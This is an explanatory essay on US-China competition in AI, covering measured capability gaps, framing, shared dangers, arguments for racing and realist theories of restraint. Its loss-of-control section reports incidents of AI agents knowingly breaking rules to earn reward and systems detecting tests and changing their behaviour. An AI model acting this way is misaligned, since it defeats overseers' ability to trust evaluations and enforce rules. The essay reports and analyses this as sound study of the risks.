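# AI competition between nations, and whether they can put humanity ahead of national interest

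## The question, the rivals and the dangers at stake

The US president, Donald Trump, and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that humans must take part in military decisions that use artificial intelligence (AI), according to the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Their governments went on competing for supremacy in AI. Bessent saw no tension between the agreement and this competition. He said American laboratories still had to keep their lead, as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

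Governments, together with the firms they support and regulate, are competing to lead in building and using AI for wealth, military strength and influence. Many countries take part, and the United States and China are ahead. Many researchers, and some officials in both countries, warn that AI could gravely harm everyone, including the winner. If they are right, each government has reason both to hurry and to hold back. It is an open question whether states can hold back for the sake of humanity when they cannot be sure that their rivals will too.

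### Where the two countries stand

The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest models available to the public. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American leaders with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese developers. The leading American firms tend to keep a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, on machines they control and sell access to the model, while the strongest Chinese models tend to be open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and alter them.

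*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score on an index of many tests and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. By this measure, China trails by about three months overall but leads by about three months among models that anyone can download. The method is limited because the lag grows as time passes without a better open release. Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out. Raschka also points out that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

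Other measurements show a longer gap. The research group Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months and at least four. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April. These figures do not contradict Raschka's, because they cover different models and dates. Together they suggest a lag of months rather than years.

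The gap between the two countries may be wider in chips. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that a large share of the world's advanced chips is made in Taiwan, whose disputed status already raises fears of a war between the powers. Both countries' AI industries depend on such chips, but Washington also restricts what China may buy. According to Bessent, the best chip Chinese customers can get under licence is the H200, a second-tier model from the American firm Nvidia, and they have ordered few of them while China builds up its own chip industry, which he thinks is "probably many years behind". But Bessent speaks for one of the competitors, and the low orders don't show whether he is right, since they could reflect confidence in Chinese chips as easily as a political wish to stop using American ones.

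How people describe the gap matters almost as much as its size. In July 2026, when Moonshot released the earlier Kimi K3, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) led with the model's wins over Anthropic's and OpenAI's best in tests of front-end coding, the work of building what users see on a website. The same month, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found it well below the leading models at hacking tasks. Both accounts of K3 can be accurate. Choosing which one goes in the headline is framing, which means presenting the same facts so that one aspect stands out, such as a contest with a rival or a danger shared with it. The choice of units also affects how large the gap seems. Raschka's figures for December allow both "three months behind" and "8 percent behind", but the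 second makes the race sound very close.

Propaganda is organised communication meant to shape opinion for a political purpose, whether its content is true or false. In October, the state newspaper China Daily reported in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that the gap was "around 3 percent, the lowest on record". That figure could be correct and the article could still be propaganda. To tell whether it is, one would have to know who arranged the coverage and why.

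American public opinion does not match the measurements. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults and found that 36% thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, and a third were not sure. The survey took place in June, before Kimi K3 came out, so that release cannot explain the answers. American leadership in AI was extremely or very important to 43%, and not too important or not important at all to 22%.

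Pew's title contains the word "race", which many writers use for any rivalry in AI. The word is more useful if it means only a competition in which each side speeds up because it believes that arriving first decides the outcome. Firms and states can compete hard for customers, talent and prestige without believing this. Trump appears to believe it. Rendall and colleagues quote his slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But a race requires both sides to believe it, and whether China's leaders do is disputed.

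### Dangers said to be shared

The most immediate of these dangers is that third parties (criminals, terrorists or other states) will use AI to attack computer networks or, as some analysts fear, to design new biological weapons. Open weights increase this danger because anybody can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies, whereas the owner of a closed model can block a user or tighten a safeguard. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, describes "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that, on three practice networks for hacking, the Chinese open-weight model did about as well as an American closed model from June, though neither finished the hardest network. A hacker with a downloaded model can attack a hospital in Shanghai as easily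 as one in Chicago. Bessent nevertheless presents the danger as a Chinese one and as a reason for America to stay ahead, though the same facts could equally support joint rules on releasing weights.

War between the powers is the danger that the Shenzhen agreement addresses, though only in part. Rendall and colleagues describe several routes to it. Faster, more automated weapons leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. Unlike missiles, AI is hard to count, so two governments could each believe that they would win. A state might also strike first because it feared that a rival's AI would soon find its nuclear submarines and mobile launchers. Keeping a human in the decision addresses the automation of force but doesn't prevent a human from deciding to strike out of fear. But the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to disarm a nuclear state,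 even attempts that used far better AI than today's, and other analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. Rendall and colleagues accept that either country is unlikely to attack a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless, but they worry that it may stop looking harmless.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop powerful AI systems. The fear is mostly about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might be as far above humans as humans are above frogs or fieldmice.

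Since September 2026 an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), has required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write AI. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the order's definition. It covers everything that federal law already calls artificial intelligence, meaning machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives set by people, including programs that recommend films. So Bessent is talking about AI in general when he says that "SI" must not act alone in major military operations, while Senator Bernie Sanders is talking about systems that do not yet exist when he calls for a ban on superintelligence. The spelling usually shows which meaning is intended, since the industry writes one word in lower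 case and the government writes two with capitals.

The argument for taking loss of control seriously starts with how developers train AI systems. They reward behaviour that stands in for what they want, and a capable system often finds unintended ways to earn the reward. Developers also don't know why a system behaves well, because many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training and lead to different behaviour later. Two incidents reported in 2026 illustrate these problems.

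Rendall and colleagues cite three reports on two incidents as evidence that AI systems, in pursuit of reward, already knowingly break the rules designed to constrain them. OpenAI and the evaluation group METR each published a report in August on a hacking incident that involved AI agents, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The third report, from the UK AI Security Institute, covers a separate security incident. Rendall and colleagues add that the most advanced systems can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes adapt their actions, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour outside it.

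When a system breaks a rule, people may still be able to correct or stop it, so this is not yet loss of control as defined above. It does support one premise of the argument, that a system may know a rule and break it anyway. How much more of the argument holds is uncertain. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues report, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, but a majority did not. Unlike the other dangers, this one also threatens the state that finishes first, which gains nothing by building a system it cannot control.

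### What "putting humanity first" can mean

Humanity's interest is usually contrasted with national interest, meaning what a government takes to be good for its own state and citizens, above all security, wealth and independence. Governments can misjudge this, as they do in several of the dangers just described. Restraint is a state's choice to slow, limit or forgo the development or use of a technology that it could pursue, so a country that trains smaller models because it cannot obtain the chips is not showing restraint.

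A government might put humanity first by acting from concern for everyone, weighing the lives of foreigners along with those of its citizens. It might go further and make a sacrifice, accepting a national loss for everyone's sake. Or it might act for mutual benefit, doing what benefits everyone because it also benefits itself, which requires no generosity.

Consider three invented countries. Orland and Pell each have a firm that is about to publish an AI model useful to criminals; Quay has no AI industry. Publishing a model earns its home country $3 billion and causes $2 billion of expected damage in each of the three countries. The results, in billions of dollars, are these:

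| Who publishes | Orland | Pell | Quay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Orland only | +1 | −2 | −2 |
| Pell only | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without an agreement, Orland and Pell both publish, because each government does better by publishing whether or not the other does. If they sign a treaty against publishing, each gains $1 billion compared with when both publish, and Quay gains $4 billion. Humanity is better off, even though neither government considered Quay or sacrificed anything. But the treaty is fragile, because either government could make another $1 billion by cheating, so each will want a way to check on the other.

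Suppose instead that there is no treaty and Orland holds back alone. This costs Orland $1 billion, whatever Pell does. A government that counted only its own citizens would not accept that loss, but one that counted everybody might, since Orland's model would do $6 billion of damage for $3 billion of gain.

An outsider could not tell from the signatures alone which motive lay behind the treaty, and the same is true of Shenzhen. Purely self-interested leaders could agree to a rule that humans must decide on major military operations, because it protects each country from the errors of its own machines.

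### Four answers

Four answers to the question of restraint have serious defenders. Some argue that the safest course is for the right country to get so far ahead that it can set the terms for everyone else. Others argue that restraint is impossible, because no authority can enforce promises between states and any country that slows down will be overtaken. A third group rejects both views and argues that the race endangers everyone in it, so the mutual benefit of restraint is reason enough for countries to hold back. A fourth holds that humanity comes first, so a government owes restraint to people beyond its borders even where its own country would lose by it.

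The disagreement is partly moral, about what governments owe to foreigners, but much of it is factual. If China is not racing, the case for winning first is less urgent, and it becomes important to know who claims that China is racing and what they gain by it. If framing AI as a national contest erodes public support for cooperation, governments that frame it this way may make restraint harder for themselves. The record on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and on ozone-destroying chemicals, bears on whether restraint is impossible or merely rare. Orland and Pell's treaty would be worth little if neither could inspect the other's data centres, and it is not obvious that real rivals could. It also matters what Washington and Beijing have agreed to, what they have refused, and whether they have sacrificed anything as a result.

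## The case for getting ahead and staying ahead

Many of the people who most want the United States to win in AI also take the shared dangers seriously. They expect superintelligence within years, fear what it could do, and conclude that democracies had better build it first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a milder version of it the same year in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Their reasoning has four premises:

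1. Superintelligence may give whoever controls it first a decisive advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals.
2. China will not stop trying to build it, whatever the United States does.
3. A decisive advantage in the hands of the Chinese Communist Party would be worse for the world than one in the hands of the United States and its allies.
4. A country with a long lead can spend some of it on making the technology safe, which a country in a close contest cannot afford to do.

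If all of this is true, the United States should get well ahead and stay there. Without the claim about safety, the argument would support racing ahead as fast as possible.

A purely national argument for staying ahead would need to show only that Chinese dominance would be bad for Americans. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that a moral argument has to show that one side's victory would be much better for everybody. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as able as the best people at every kind of mental work.) Supporters often claim this. Aschenbrenner says he wants democracies to win because he does not know what the right values are, and trusts societies that can correct their mistakes. Amodei writes of the dignity and equality "that we owe to every human being on earth". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called his August 2026 essay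 *The future is for everyone*. Rendall and colleagues report that he stressed in it the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Trump's statements are plainer. "We are leading China, and all others," he said in September, "and will continue to do so."

### From a lead to dominance

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate how much a technological lead can matter. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. But the coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology, with guided bombs, better sensors and early stealth aircraft, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists to compress a century of military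 progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as large a military advantage as the coalition had. A lead of a few months might be enough if there is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems ever faster.

Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could probably neutralize those too. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of mouse-sized drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile.

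In 2024 he thought China could catch up because it could make adequate chips, build power stations much faster than America, and steal American algorithms. He thought a safety treaty was "fanciful" because a country that secretly broke it might win everything. He wanted the democracies to have a lead of perhaps two years. Once they were clearly going to win, they would offer China a deal. The United States would leave China's internal affairs alone and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept rules on safety and on who may have the technology.

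Amodei called his plan an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, expand its AI quickly and delay its adversaries by keeping chips and chip-making equipment from them. It would use AI to gain military superiority and would share AI's benefits with any country that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would find it better to take the same bargain than to "fight a superior foe". He hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the West's position at the end of the Cold War.

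In 2026 Amodei still wanted democracies to lead in AI, but he gave more thought to how they should use that lead. In January, his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would carry on. But it argued that denying them chips for a few years would give democracies a buffer they could use to build AI more carefully. By September he thought they should start using it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer, and that developers must slow down so that work on the risks could keep up. The essay also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

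### Two ideas of winning

American officials often have a different victory in mind. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes David Sacks, who as Trump's AI czar defined winning as "the whole world consolidates around the American tech stack". The stack is the technologies an AI service depends on, from chips and data centres to models and applications. Sacks also expected AI to run the armies of the future, so his interest was not only commercial. But a country can win most of the world's customers without building superintelligence, and vice versa.

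The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote the plan's statement that it is "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". Its three parts cover faster innovation, data centres and electricity at home, and diplomacy and security abroad, including exports of the full American AI stack to friendly countries. Most of the plan is closer to Sacks's idea of winning than to Aschenbrenner's.

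People who want the world to run on American technology may see a Chinese company that buys American chips as a customer won, while people who expect AI to give one country a decisive advantage see a better-equipped rival. Amodei compares the case for selling chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings.

The two contests also differ in what losing would mean. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that there is no "GDP race", because economic growth has no finishing line and a country that falls behind can catch up later. If the United States lost the contest for customers, its firms would lose a lot of money and its government some influence, but the country would not be at anyone's mercy. That contest is therefore a much weaker reason for taking risks with safety.

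### China's counterpart

China's government has its own reasons for building up AI, which it also presents as good for the world. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative says all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system, and opposes exclusive groups that obstruct others. In April 2025 Xi told the Communist Party's Politburo that China should pursue self-reliance in AI, including in advanced chips and basic software. These positions support each other, because a country can do little with a right to develop AI if its rivals can cut off its chips.

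Both positions are hard to reconcile with the entente, even though neither requires China to arrive first or even to believe in a decisive advantage. Beijing sees every measure that preserves a democratic lead by keeping chips from China as an attempt to deny it a right that every country has. Stan reports that Beijing dismissed Amodei's September essay as a Cold War script, even though the essay proposed that American companies slow down.

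### Would the lead be decisive?

Aschenbrenner himself says that a lead of a couple of years would mean complete dominance, but that a lead of a few months would be enough only in an intelligence explosion. America's AI models are currently months ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use numbered levels of capability to show why a small lead may not be enough. A country with level-30 AI might be able to dominate a country stuck at level 15 but not one at level 29.

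Followers can also keep up by training their models on the outputs of the leader's models, or by stealing the leader's weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rate the security of AI companies in 2025 at two or three on a five-level scale, where only level five would stop a major state's best efforts. An intelligence explosion might allow a leader to pull away, but it would also increase the risk that the leader loses control of its AI, in which case no country would have the advantage.

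Amodei replies that each generation of AI can help to design the next, so a small lead could grow until nobody could catch up. Aschenbrenner agrees that the laboratories are easy to steal from and wants them locked down. These are fair answers, but they make the case depend on a very fast intelligence explosion and very good security, and it is uncertain whether the United States would have either.

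A decisive advantage would also have to overcome nuclear weapons. According to Rendall and colleagues, James Fearon expects countermeasures to protect these weapons even from a superintelligence, and he also argues that even the most brilliant invention has to go through procurement and production before it changes anything.

A rough calculation suggests that a disarming strike would have to be nearly perfect. Suppose a country has 200 warheads and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. Katzke and Futerman observe in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the United States might win an all-out war with China but is not willing to lose a major city to do so. The calculation leaves out two possibilities that favour the attacker. Missile defences might stop a surviving warhead,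 and a cyberattack on the systems that control the weapons could disable many at once, so the warheads' chances of survival might not be independent.

Amodei worries about attacks of this second sort, including attacks on the satellites that detect launches and attempts to undermine the loyalty of the people who operate nuclear weapons. He adds that a country might conquer another through surveillance and propaganda, with no clear point at which a nuclear response would make sense. He admits that all of this may be infeasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that. The risk is a good reason to protect nuclear forces better, as he recommends, but a weaker reason to race, because Chinese leaders who are just as unsure of their own deterrent have the same reason to be alarmed.

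Other researchers doubt that AI will change the world as fast as the argument requires. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, whom Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, judge from the history of earlier general-purpose technologies that AI is unlikely to bring quick military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. An army with an excellent drone design must still build the drones, train people to use them and rewrite its plans. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a broad family of views in which AI takes over much human work but does not enable any country to prevail over all the others.

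Aschenbrenner answers that robots will remove the bottleneck by building more robots. They may, but until then factories and power stations matter a great deal, and Aschenbrenner himself says that China is better than America at building things. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks why people who fear a Chinese lead in AI models treat the models as decisive and pay so little attention to manufacturing, energy, engineers and alliances.

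### The rival, and what victory would bring

Nobody in this debate expects China to give up AI while America continues, and even Bauschard, a critic of Amodei's, agrees that the United States cannot just stop. But developing AI is different from racing to superintelligence, and only a Chinese race would make an American one urgent. Whether China is racing is disputed. Aschenbrenner's 2024 text describes what the Communist Party would do "if and when" it woke up to AGI.

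Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that if the United States raced, it could convince Chinese leaders that they must race too to avoid domination, and so make its own prediction of a race come true. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply to the 2024 essays, accuses him of helping to create the dangerous world that he claims only to describe. Aschenbrenner expects the technology itself to alert Beijing, through soaring revenues and the automation of programming, whatever Americans say about it. Both accounts may be partly right. Chinese leaders can see the revenues, and they can also read that the head of a leading American AI company wants democracies to have "robust military superiority".

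Supporters can cite a lot of evidence for their claim that a Chinese victory would be worse for the world. Aschenbrenner cites the detention of a million Uyghurs, the suppression of Hong Kong and the surveillance of ordinary citizens. He fears that AI would make such a government permanent, because robot police and soldiers would never join a coup or a revolt. Amodei adds that the Chinese people would probably suffer most.

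Katzke and Futerman agree that American dominance would be preferable if America remained a liberal democracy, but they doubt that it would. A superintelligence able to overpower foreign armies could also overpower domestic opponents, and only a few people would control it: a company, the leader of a government project, or some part of the security services. Amodei concedes much of this. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second, after the Chinese Communist Party, on his list of those who might misuse AI to seize power. He wants an absolute ban on using AI for domestic mass surveillance and propaganda, and strict oversight of autonomous weapons. Katzke and Futerman worry that a project built quickly and in secret would leave no time for oversight.

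China's leaders would also have little reason to trust the deal that Aschenbrenner would offer them. Once the United States could impose its will on everybody, nothing would force it to keep a promise of non-interference, and other supporters of an American lead don't want to make that promise. Amodei hoped in 2024 that a democratic lead would gradually spread democracy everywhere, and in 2026 he favoured helping democratic intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside".

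### Spending the lead

A longer lead gives a developer more room to be careful, other things being equal, but racing to build that lead also uses up time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reason that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers will have half as long to learn from each generation of models before a more dangerous one arrives. Supporters of speed answer that safety researchers need advanced models, both to study and to help with the work, so a slowdown would hold them back too. But much safety research consists of testing whether a system is dangerous, and a bad result is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

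The lead would also have to be longer than it is now. Aschenbrenner imagines a six-month pause in the middle of an intelligence explosion. If China kept its previous pace during the pause, a seven-month American lead, the average since 2023 according to Epoch AI, would shrink to one month. A three-month lead, which Raschka measured in December, would leave the US three months behind. Amodei proposes stretching the lead to a few years by withholding chips from China. He doubts it can last longer, because China will eventually make its own.

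Even a country with enough of a lead has to be willing to give some of it up. An early test came in September 2026, when the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments as part of a proposed slowdown, which the Atlantic Council examined in *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). Others who wanted America to win were appalled. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, praised Trump's instinct that whoever wins AI wins. This is awkward for the argument, because people who build a lead out of fear of China are reluctant to give any of it up for the same reason.

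### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman argue against the case for racing using its own assumptions. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. They then ask what a rational rival would do.

If Washington could not tolerate a Chinese superintelligence, Beijing could not tolerate an American one either. As the American project neared success, China might attack its data centres and chip factories with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, hoping the war would stay limited. The danger would be small only under unlikely conditions. Chinese leaders might not realise what was coming, but then they would not be racing and America would have no need to race either. The United States might hide the project, but its electricity use and supply chains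 would probably reveal it. Or Chinese leaders might not attack because they expected to win, but then the contest would be so close that neither side would have time for safety. Better protection against spies would help keep China from stealing the technology and erasing America's lead, but it would also give China more reason to attack.

If the same assumptions hold, loss of control is also more likely. Other countries could match or interrupt a gradual improvement, so a decisive advantage would probably have to come from a sudden jump in capability. That would leave the least time to work out how to control the result. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would be safer if neither raced. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, likewise argues that the entente strategy is against America's own security interests, regardless of its ethics.

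Aschenbrenner expects the temptation to strike first to be "tremendous", and he wants to offer China a deal partly to prevent a last desperate attack. But he can reply that America would still face these dangers if it held back and China built superintelligence anyway.

Katzke and Futerman show the force of this reply with an example. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which would lead either to loss of control or to Chinese dominance. A government that considers those two outcomes equally bad will go ahead, since a 10 percent chance of disaster is better than a 20 percent one.

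A government that considers loss of control worse than Chinese dominance might not go ahead. Suppose that China would also have a 10 percent chance of losing control. Holding back then carries a 2 percent risk of loss of control and an 18 percent risk of Chinese dominance. If the United States goes ahead, it removes the risk of Chinese dominance but raises the risk of loss of control to 10 percent, an increase of 8 percentage points. That is a bad trade for anyone who thinks loss of control is more than two and a quarter times as bad as Chinese dominance (18 divided by 8), as people who expect loss of control to kill everyone surely would.

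If an agreement could reduce the chance of China building superintelligence from 20 percent to less than 10, even a government that saw no difference between the two outcomes would do better to hold back. Aschenbrenner calls treaties fanciful because he doesn't believe one could do that.

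## The case that states cannot afford restraint

Aschenbrenner's doubts about treaties concern China in particular. Many scholars of international relations, known as realists, would have similar doubts about any two powerful rivals, even if both wanted only to be left alone. Realists think states act mainly from a need for power and security, and they expect a leader's ideals or private fears to make little difference. If they are right, Trump and Xi could both believe that superintelligence might kill everyone and still be unable to stop building it.

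### Anarchy and self-help

In international relations, anarchy means that no authority above states can enforce their agreements. If one state breaks an agreement, the other cannot ask a court to enforce it, as a company could with a broken contract.

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz built an influential theory on this fact. In *Reckless States and Realism*, John Mearsheimer, another realist, explains that the theory assumes that states are the key actors, with nobody above them, and that their first aim is to survive. Since no one else is bound to rescue a state, it has to look after itself, which Waltz called self-help. So it watches the balance of power closely and tries to be somewhat stronger than its likely rivals.

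Jervis (1978) explains in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that anarchy creates problems even for states that are content with what they have. A government cannot bind its successors, so a rival that is friendly now may be hostile in ten years. States that depend on foreign supplies also want to control the source, because no authority guarantees access. British statesman Arthur Balfour complained that every five years or so he found a new territory that Britain had to guard to protect the gateways to India, and that the gateways kept getting further from India. Washington and Beijing have a similar reason to guard their access to Taiwan's chip factories.

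A British army memo of 1903, which Jervis quotes, shows how officials reason in this position. Its author was considering a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain if it alone built one, and would be much worse off if Russia alone did. If both did, they would waste money but end up level. He recommended building, without mentioning the fourth possibility, that neither country would build. People can leave out the same possibility when they argue that America must build superintelligence because China will.

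But states don't always behave like this, even though anarchy is always present. Jervis asks why we are "not all dead", and part of his answer is that states are harder to destroy than people. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see whether its rival keeps a promise. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the country would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead for a while, but supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain.

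The same disagreement divides people over AI. A country that fears only losing customers can risk some restraint and speed up again if its rival cheats, but that risk is too great for a country that fears its rival will gain a decisive advantage. Anarchy alone doesn't determine which fear is justified.

### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950 for a situation in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, so they respond in kind. Jervis contrasts this with life inside a country, where a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbours. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy strong enough to protect its shipping, but any such navy could also cut Germany off from its trade and colonies. The foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet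 would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Grey was partly right, but he overlooked the threat that the British navy posed to Germany's trade and colonies.

The dilemma gets worse when leaders don't know they are in it. In 1949 the US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, told a Senate committee that any nation which felt threatened by the NATO treaty should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." A government that is sure its own arms are defensive will take a rival's objections as a sign of guilt. American chip controls make this mistake more likely. Amodei sees them as a way to gain time for safety, but China has responded by building up its own chip industry. An American who thinks the controls are harmless could easily take this as proof that China is racing.

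Realists often point to the opposite mistake. In the 1930s British leaders, who thought misunderstanding had helped cause the previous war, treated Hitler as an insecure man with limited grievances. Jervis writes that this policy "helped destroy Europe".

How severe the dilemma is depends on two conditions, in Jervis's account. One is whether it is easier to destroy an opponent's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. The other is whether weapons and policies that protect a state also enable it to attack. Together they give four possible worlds:

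| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Arms for attack and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states arm like aggressors and have reason to strike first. Europe before 1914 came close to this. | A dilemma exists, but rivals can all be fairly secure. Most of history is like this. |
| **Arms for attack and defence look different** | There is no dilemma, but aggression may pay. States get some warning of it. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have no reason to buy weapons of attack. |

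Nuclear missiles on submarines illustrate the lower row. They can destroy cities in retaliation but are of little use against other submarines. One side can therefore build more without forcing the other to follow, if both think the ability to retaliate is enough.

AI belongs mostly in the upper row, where offence and defence are hard to tell apart. A model that finds flaws in software can help an engineer repair them or a hacker exploit them. A fort is defensive because it cannot move, but an army can copy a model and use it anywhere. Jervis observes that governments worry most about a new railway when it has no commercial value, because then only an army could want it. Data centres nearly always have commercial value, so a big one is weak evidence of aggressive plans, but its civilian tenants don't offer a rival much reassurance either. The two sides therefore can't simply ban offensive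 AI, and they may get little warning that a peaceful programme has changed its purpose.

Some AI systems are still fairly clearly offensive or defensive. When diplomats between the world wars argued that no one could separate offensive from defensive weapons, Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that there are clear cases of both even if the line between them is blurred. A swarm of drones designed to hunt missile launchers is offensive, while a program that checks a hospital's own network is defensive. Rendall and colleagues report that several writers want to steer development towards AI that helps defenders, though how far anyone can do this needs more research.

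It is less clear whether AI makes attack easier. That depends partly on how much a defender must spend to offset each dollar an attacker spends. In computer security, a defender who gets a powerful model first can fix flaws before anyone exploits them, but an organisation that fixes its systems slowly gains little from the model. The answer also depends on whether striking first brings an advantage, and so on whether a first strike could disarm the other side, which Aschenbrenner expects and Fearon doubts.

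Leaders act on their beliefs about whether attack or defense has the advantage, and those beliefs can be badly wrong. Bismarck's wars were quick and decisive, with fairly small losses, so before 1914 most European leaders expected the next war to be the same. They armed quickly and felt strong pressure to move first. Trenches and machine guns then gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis says that if the armies had known this would happen, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. Aschenbrenner makes the same kind of inference when he uses the Gulf War, which was short and lopsided, to predict the next war. He may be right, but if both governments believe him, they will have reason to race either way.

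### Offensive realism

In Waltz's theory, states want somewhat more power than their rivals. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), Mearsheimer argued that great powers want as much power as they can get, a theory called offensive realism. Each has some ability to attack, and none can be sure what another will want later, so a state is safest as a hegemon, so strong that no other can seriously threaten it. Glenn Snyder, reviewing the book in *Mearsheimer's World*, called it "a major theoretical advance" but objected to its pessimism.

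Mearsheimer thought dominating the whole world was nearly impossible, because armies have trouble conquering across oceans and nuclear-armed rivals can retaliate. A great power would normally have to settle for dominating its own region. A decisive advantage in AI might remove both obstacles, which would make offensive realism's predictions more alarming for AI than for tanks or ships.

Maurizio Tinnirello, in *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system* (2019), applies the theory to AI. He discusses both the strong likelihood that AI will be used for war and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "common good principle", according to which developers should build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. An offensive realist would object that the principle requires a state to give up what might be the only weapon that could make it permanently safe, and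 to trust its rivals to do the same. Rendall and colleagues cite Tinnirello for the idea that a decisive advantage could take the world from anarchy to hierarchy, with one state above the rest. A government that expects this to happen will want its own state to be the one on top.

This reasoning assumes that the winner would stay in control of its superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues point out that if it did not, the superintelligence might end up dominant instead, so a state's wish to survive can also be a reason not to race. Bids for power can also backfire by making other states distrustful. After 1871 Bismarck wanted other countries to help him preserve the existing order, but his earlier wars had left them too suspicious to be much help.

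### Relative gains

A deal can benefit both sides and still fail because one side would benefit more. Absolute gains are what a state gets from an agreement, and relative gains are what it gets compared with its rival. Under anarchy a partner may later become an enemy, and it could turn its larger share into weapons. Joseph Grieco made this argument in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), a reply to scholars who thought that international institutions could do a lot to help states cooperate. He also gave a formula for how much a deal is worth to a state:

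U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain, W is its rival's gain, and k is the state's sensitivity to the gap between the two gains. Grieco thought k was always above zero, even among allies.

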